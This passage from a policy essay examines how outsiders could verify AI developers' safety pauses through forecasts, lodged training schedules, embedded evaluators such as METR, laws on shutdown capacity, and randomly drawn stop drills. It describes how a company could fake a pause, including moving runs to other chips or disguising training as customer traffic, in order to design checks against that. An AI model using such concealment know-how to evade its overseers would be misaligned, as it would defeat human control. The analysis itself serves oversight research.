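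Tighter wording does not entirely prevent this. One Manifold question requires the announcement to cite safety as the primary reason and to involve a concrete action, so a developer that stopped quietly would not count as having stopped. A trader on Kalshi complained in January that companies "routinely pause development" and delay releases over safety concerns. If he was right, the 10% price in June depended less on developers' willingness to pause than on whether *The New York Times*, which Kalshi uses to verify the outcome, would report a pause.

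Platforms can change the terms too. Traders had already bet nearly $3 million on when Anthropic would release Mythos when, on 9 June, the company released Fable, a more limited model from the same family. Polymarket then added a rule that any model Anthropic described as "Mythos-class" would count, which angered people who had bet on other dates, according to Fanpage.it's Italian report *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*. Regulators may also intervene. After a federal order, Kalshi suspended bets on what President Trump would mention, as CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports. Bets on a company's announcement are similar in that a few people control the outcome.

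### Schedules lodged beforehand

Registering a schedule in advance would also let outsiders check when a run had been due to start, which they could not do for Anthropic's delayed run. Before each large run, the developer would record the planned start date, the computing power, data and staff the run needs, and the work that must be finished first. It would also record what it intends to do if, for example, a security test fails in the final month.

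A company that wants to keep its plans from rivals can leave a sealed copy with an auditor. Or it can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, and release the file later. With fingerprints alone, it could prepare one schedule for November and another for January, publish both codes, and later release only the schedule that suited it. The rules should therefore allow one schedule per run and have one custodian hold all the schedules.

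The developer could still register an unrealistically early date to make ordinary lateness look like a sacrifice. Comparing its past schedules with actual start dates would help correct for this. If a company's last five runs began an average of four weeks late, an announced six-week safety delay should count as about two weeks. The custodian could also visit shortly before the planned date to check that the chips, data and staff are ready.

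In section 4, an unchecked delay raised a 50% belief in a company's commitment to 60%, and a confirmed delay raised it to 86%. A lodged schedule without a visit falls between the two. If it reduced the share of uncommitted developers that could announce such a delay from 40% to 30%, while 60% of committed ones still would, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the belief would rise to 67%. Most of the remaining gain would come from the visit.

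Recording the intended response in advance would also help outsiders judge whether the actual response was complete. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that Anthropic moved more than 100 specialists to security and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities. Without a list made beforehand, nobody outside the company can tell whether this was all the work it thought necessary or only the part it could finish by January.

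### Nearer questions

Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions that resolve often. The easiest are about whether a developer publishes a report when it said it would. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with every frontier model release, so anyone can forecast whether the report will appear on release day and check the answer within hours. A harder question would be whether a developer keeps to a timeline it set itself, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors, which forecasters could check if somebody can inspect the records.

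It is harder to forecast when a developer will declare that a model has reached a threshold. In January 2025, six forecasters gave a 27% chance in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* that OpenAI would rate a model High for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk by the end of the year. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry that July. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), the only forecaster expected OpenAI to report High capability in cybersecurity in April 2026 and Critical in April 2027. OpenAI reached those levels in February and September 2026. The forecasts were all too slow, but seven entries are too few to test forecasting. OpenAI also adopted the High ratings as a precaution, so on a strict reading it might never have reported a model as having "achieved" them.

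Questions about how long a company will withhold a finished model rank above these. In mid-August 2026, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) showed a 13% chance of release by the end of the month, 40% by 15 September and 78% by 30 September. Traders had staked over $161,000, about six times the February total for Kalshi's pause contract, so forecasters will evidently bet on how long a model will be withheld when the model is famous and the date is close.

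Forty or fifty such questions a year would show which forecasters are accurate, which wordings cause disputes, and whether a developer keeps small promises. They could not show that a forecaster who predicts release dates well can also predict a pause, because she may simply understand product schedules. For a developer, the questions would work like the easy test in section 2, so missed deadlines would be more informative than punctual reports.

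### The five questions applied

The table assumes that an outside panel measures the trigger and that one custodian holds the schedules.

| | Conditional forecast by outsiders | Lodged schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Would it cost an uncommitted developer more than it gains? | It costs the developer nothing | Slightly, because ordinary lateness no longer passes as caution |
| Does someone else fix the timing or baseline? | Yes, the panel decides whether the event has occurred | Partly, if the custodian checks that the run is ready |
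| Can outsiders see the result? | Yes, but only if the event comes | Yes, once the custodian unseals it |
| Are the stakes close to those at the trigger? | Yes, but only at the trigger itself | They depend on the length of the delay |
| Are the terms safe from change by the developer? | Mostly, if the wording is fixed and the panel has access | Yes, after lodging |

The forecast falls short on the fourth and third questions. Nobody can score it until the moment outsiders wanted to prepare for, and until then it is only as good as the forecasters' information. An outsider who has already adjusted her opinion of OpenAI for the 2026 halts should not count a resulting rise in a market price as further evidence.

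## Could outsiders run these tests or check the results?

Drills, halting plans and lodged schedules depend on someone outside the company being able to check them. If only the developer sees a result, it can report a pass even if it failed. In the hard test from section 2, 70% of committed developers and 20% of uncommitted ones passed, so a pass raised the probability that a company was committed from 50% to 78%. If nobody checks, and half of the uncommitted developers that fail claim to have passed, 60% of uncommitted developers report a pass. A reported pass then raises the probability only to 54%, no more than a pass on the easy test did.

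Outside checks can help even if they miss some false claims. If they expose four in five, the share of uncommitted developers with an apparent pass falls to 28%, and the probability that a developer with an apparent pass is committed rises to 71%. Outsiders can do this only if they can see the right records and publish what they find.

### What an outsider would need to see

A columnist writes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that a data centre training a successor model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. This is a slight exaggeration, since pretraining ties thousands of chips together in a way that a data centre's operator could probably recognise. But in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating text, which looks a lot like serving customers. Outsiders therefore need the developer's own records to tell the two apart.

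The training log is the most direct evidence of a pause. It records each step of a run, so a real halt shows up as a gap in the timestamps between consecutive steps. If the software sent an outsider a digital fingerprint of the log every hour, the company could not rewrite the log afterwards undetected. But the log covers only one run, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

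Records of computing use can show whether a developer has moved a paused run to other chips, if the records are precise enough. Suppose a developer with 500,000 chips pauses a run that was using 100,000 of them. If an outsider cannot account for 5% of the company's total use, the company could have 25,000 chips running unnoticed, enough to continue the paused run at a quarter of its speed. Over a two-week pause, it could secretly complete the equivalent of three and a half days of training at full speed.

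Interviews with staff can reveal what the records miss, such as a copy of the model that another team is training under a different name. If 40 engineers know about a secret run and each has a 97% chance of keeping quiet when asked, there is only a 30% chance that all 40 will keep quiet. The real chance that they all keep quiet is probably higher, because colleagues influence one another and many hold shares in the company. Interviewers should at least speak to staff without a manager present.

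An outsider can use these sources to confirm that a run stopped, but not that the company gave anything up by stopping it. To show that, the outsider also needs the original schedule and evidence that the run was ready to start on time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No outsider is publicly known to have checked a pause in this way. The deepest access anyone has described was METR's at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would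 not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

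Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is plausible, since rivals would want to know what was speeding up Anthropic's research.

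The same argument is weaker for a check on a pause. An evaluator could confirm that a run stopped on one date and resumed on another without explaining how the model works. Anthropic has already let METR publish similar information. METR's report says that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had paused only non-essential training and some reinforcement learning during part of that period, so the dates don't contradict its account. They are too coarse to show whether the pause delayed any of the three models. Exact dates and totals of computing use would have helped to settle that.

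METR's access also helped with recognising a trigger. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

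In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' later findings, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

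METR, which did not face the pressure on developers to judge their models below a threshold (Section 3), read the same figures less favourably than Anthropic did and published its view. This is the best evidence so far that outside evaluators can make a developer's threshold decisions more honest. But METR could only disagree in public, and Anthropic still made the decision.

### The review at OpenAI

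OpenAI gave outsiders less access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and had to use OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future.

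The evaluators were probably on site for part of OpenAI's two-week training pause, but they were examining the system that monitors its agents, not checking whether training had stopped. As section 4 noted, they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to that system either. Confirming a repair, like confirming a halt, requires someone to go back and check after the company says the work is done. The public therefore mostly has to rely on OpenAI's word for both the summer pause and the repairs.

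### Employee-like access and its exceptions

In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The evaluators could talk to staff directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access.

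Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that they are supposed to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow. A pause is one such practice.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work on these terms, separately from the study of research speed. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical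 and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

thezvi praised the September promises but wrote that they had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because neither company was giving evaluators the full access of an employee. He thinks the reason is that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The companies' own explanation is similar. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters reported in October that AI companies also feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals.

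The exceptions matter less for checking a pause than they seem to. An evaluator can see that a run has stopped without knowing the model's architecture. The lack of customer data is more of a problem, because a company could disguise training as customer traffic. Total traffic figures would expose most of that without revealing what any customer wrote.

Team size is a bigger limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's company sells security services, but he is probably right about a general audit. Six people could follow one halted run, a much smaller job, if they set other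 work aside.

Anthropic's delay of its November pretraining run would have been a good first case for an outside check. METR's team was already inside the company as the original date approached, and could probably have checked whether the chips, data and staff were ready. No such check has been published. METR could publish a short statement on whether the date was real and how ready the run was without giving away many secrets.

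### The evaluators' dependence

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it accepts model access and free model use from the companies for its research. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a company that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time.

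METR has been open about some of the effects. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers and says that METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. A reader commented that, according to a footnote, companies could leave the process silently at any time and METR had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR's new right to question Anthropic's redactions in public is an improvement, but METR still has to decide whether a dispute is worth the risk to its access.

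This would matter most if an evaluator found that a company had kept training during a pause, since that finding would probably end the relationship. In the opening example, a pass was worth 71% when outsiders exposed four in five false claims. If they kept quiet about half of what they caught, it would be worth only 61%. A contract could reduce the temptation to keep quiet by guaranteeing access for, say, two years and requiring the company to say publicly if it ended the arrangement early. It would be better for a public body to assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers.

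### What the law requires

None of the rules below is known to require a rehearsed stop.

| Instrument | Status | What it asks for on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A written procedure for responding to safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A written procedure for responding to safety incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | A written procedure, with independent audits |
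| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | A written procedure, and a promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | A working stop |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None of these, but outside auditors or evaluators |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company responds to serious safety incidents, but the company decides whether that includes stopping a run. Two other parts of the law would help outsiders more. It forbids materially false statements about whether the company is following its framework, so a company could break the law by faking a pause and claiming to have made it under the framework. It also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation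 if they report a serious danger, which makes them better witnesses.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a charge by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise about internal use in the more widely read policy without violating the framework that California enforces.

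New York's law follows a similar pattern. Illinois's audits are more promising because an auditor could ask for proof that a written procedure works, though one who only compared documents would learn little about whether anyone could carry it out. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An Anthropic policy lead later said the company would change that language.

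The EU code comes closest to a pause trigger. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement, so the problem from section 3 remains. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and can fine it for refusing. Such a request would test the company's willingness to withhold a model, but it would not stop training.

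In the United States, requirements for a working shutdown system have so far appeared only in bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress has a similar aim. Such a law would provide good evidence of a developer's ability to stop if officials tested the shutdown system themselves. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the law with a system that nobody had ever used under pressure.

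Perez gives an example involving a much simpler machine. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and some tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The law required the button and the sign, but that did not lead any of the riders to use it.

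Perez also had two language models code 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical. For economic and social harms, it was mostly legal or institutional. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did the coding, but they suggest that a law on agents should require working equipment as well as assign authority. Perez recommends a duty to maintain the capacity to halt an agent at every site where someone could do so, and a legal right of access for supervisors and independent evaluators.

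### Who should call an unannounced test

A chief executive who orders a surprise test will know it is coming, and a safety officer who stops the company's most expensive run may not want to do it again. An embedded evaluator is better placed to call a surprise test, because it can see when a large run is under way. But an evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill would be reluctant to order the one-day stop in section 5, which would cost the company $13 million.

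Choosing the dates of the stops by lottery would take some of the blame for them off the evaluator. The company could agree by contract to three one-day stops a year, costing about $39 million in total in that example, on dates that the evaluator draws at random and keeps secret. One named executive could refuse a stop if it would endanger people or damage equipment, and the evaluator would publish each refusal. Someone independent of the company, such as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could give the order while the evaluator watched and timed the response. A public authority would be a better choice for a two-week hold, since few companies would let a non-profit impose a $183 million loss.

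No US authority has a clear general power to run these tests or check the results. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The closest thing to a surprise test by an outsider was the Commerce Department's order that month restricting access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take one of them down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It complied while disputing the reasons, which showed outsiders that it could withdraw a product quickly, but not whether it could stop training or whether it would do either without an order.

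### When rivals test together

Rivals could lose less ground by agreeing to hold their drills at the same time (see section 5), but the agreement might break competition law, and so might sharing training schedules to arrange the dates. Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that rivals can set limits together.

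Developers could avoid most of the antitrust difficulty by signing separate contracts with the same evaluator. The evaluator would draw a different date for each company and keep it secret from the others. Over a year, every company would lose the same number of days without making an agreement with a rival. The evaluator would have to be careful, because courts can treat a deal arranged through a middleman as a deal between competitors. The companies could also ask the US Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge the plan. If a statute required the drills, the problem would largely disappear, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another.

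Competition law is a fair reason for caution about joint halts, but it does not explain why no developer has invited an evaluator to stop one of its own runs for a day, since that would require no agreement with other developers.
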